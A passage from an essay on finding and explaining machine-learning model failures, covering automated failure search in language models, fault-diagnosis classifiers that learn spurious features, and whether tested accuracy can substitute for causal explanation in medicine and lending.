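The experiment also raises doubt about how useful the tools were even when they worked. Someone who already suspects the hospital tag can paste it onto a few images and see whether the output changes, which is how the researchers identified the faulty networks. That test is simpler than a heat map and gives fewer false alarms.

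### Automated diagnosis

If people can't think of the right cause, a program might test many more possibilities. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for a language model's failures and sorts them into patterns. A second language model writes questions with checkable answers, either on new topics or as variations on earlier questions. For each wrong answer it describes the error, and the system groups failures with similar questions and errors. Finally, a language model reads typical failures from each group, along with borderline failures and similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, and writes a description of the pattern.

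ProbeLLM found 10 groups of failures in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 19 in a small Llama model, where existing tests had revealed four in each. A test question cost less than 10 cents. The groups are useful for deciding what to investigate. Huang and colleagues define a failure pattern as one whose cases share "a common error mechanism or underlying cause", but the system groups cases by the text of the questions and errors. Two wrong answers about dates might look alike even though one comes from a misread question and the other from a false fact in the training data. To find the cause, someone would still have to change the suspected feature and run the model again, as Karvonen and colleagues' investigator did with Gemma.

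Huang and colleagues also trained two models further on the failures they had found. The models improved on similar questions without getting worse on general tests, so a list of failures can be enough to repair a model.

Other tools try to identify the cause directly. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, June 2026) suggests that common tests overstate their accuracy. Jahan collected 5,542 training runs from 38 programs, each with a deliberately introduced fault, and trained a classifier to identify the type of fault from measurements such as the error during the first few rounds of training. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.469 when its training data included other runs of the same programs, but 0.279 when the programs were new to it. Guessing among the four fault types would give 0.25.

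The diagnostic tool had itself learned a spurious feature. Its classifier had mostly learned to recognise the programs, and the usual test did not reveal this. Jahan used the same measurements to predict which of the 38 programs a run came from, and was right 62% of the time. In a version with six fault types, shuffling the fault labels within each program lowered the score only from 0.47 to 0.41, because a classifier that recognises a program can still predict its most common fault.

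The simpler task of detecting runs whose error would explode did carry over to new programs. Measurements from the first round of training, including how sharply the error curves around the current weights, detected these runs very well. But an exploding error is only a symptom, and the study covers faults in training runs, not wrong answers from finished models.

### Whether tested accuracy is enough

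Given these obstacles, perhaps users should worry less about causes, as London argues for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. Some treatments with convincing theories behind them have turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when causes are poorly understood, careful testing is a better guide than an explanation, and that it would be a mistake to choose a less accurate model because people can understand it. He adds that hospitals should use a model only for the tasks on which it has been tested.

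This is a strong argument against requiring an explanation in every case. A patient is better off with an opaque model that misses 2% of tumours than with a readable one that misses 5%, if those figures hold for patients like her. Adebayo and colleagues' results strengthen the argument, because an explanation that reassures people about a faulty model is worse than an accurate error rate.

It is hard to know whether a model's test results will hold in later use. If a model makes no serious error in n independent test cases, its true rate of such errors is probably below about 3/n, so 3,000 clean cases support a limit of 0.1%. But this assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. The lender's model B could pass any number of tests on applicants from area 1 and then wrongly refuse people from area 3. The eye-disease models performed alike until D'Amour and colleagues tested them on images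 from another camera. Attackers make the problem worse because they can produce any number of adversarial examples, which almost never appear in ordinary tests.

Someone who knows the cause of a failure can predict where it will recur. If a model relies on a hospital's tag, it will probably do worse at hospitals that don't use the tag, and a developer can check this before selling the model to them. A developer who knows only that the model was wrong about 12 patients can't tell whether the next hospital will see none of these errors or hundreds.

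London could reply that hospitals should test the model again at each new site and keep monitoring it, as regulators do with drugs. That is good advice, and it works when errors come to light quickly. But a missed tumour may go unnoticed for years, and a refused loan applicant never gets the chance to show that he would have repaid.

Disagreement between copies of a model can give some warning of a failure, even without an explanation of its cause. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of copies disagreed about 25% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several copies and referring a case to a doctor when they disagree. This helps with failures that depend on the seed, but not with a fault that all the copies share, such as reliance on ink marks, because they will all give the same wrong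 answer.
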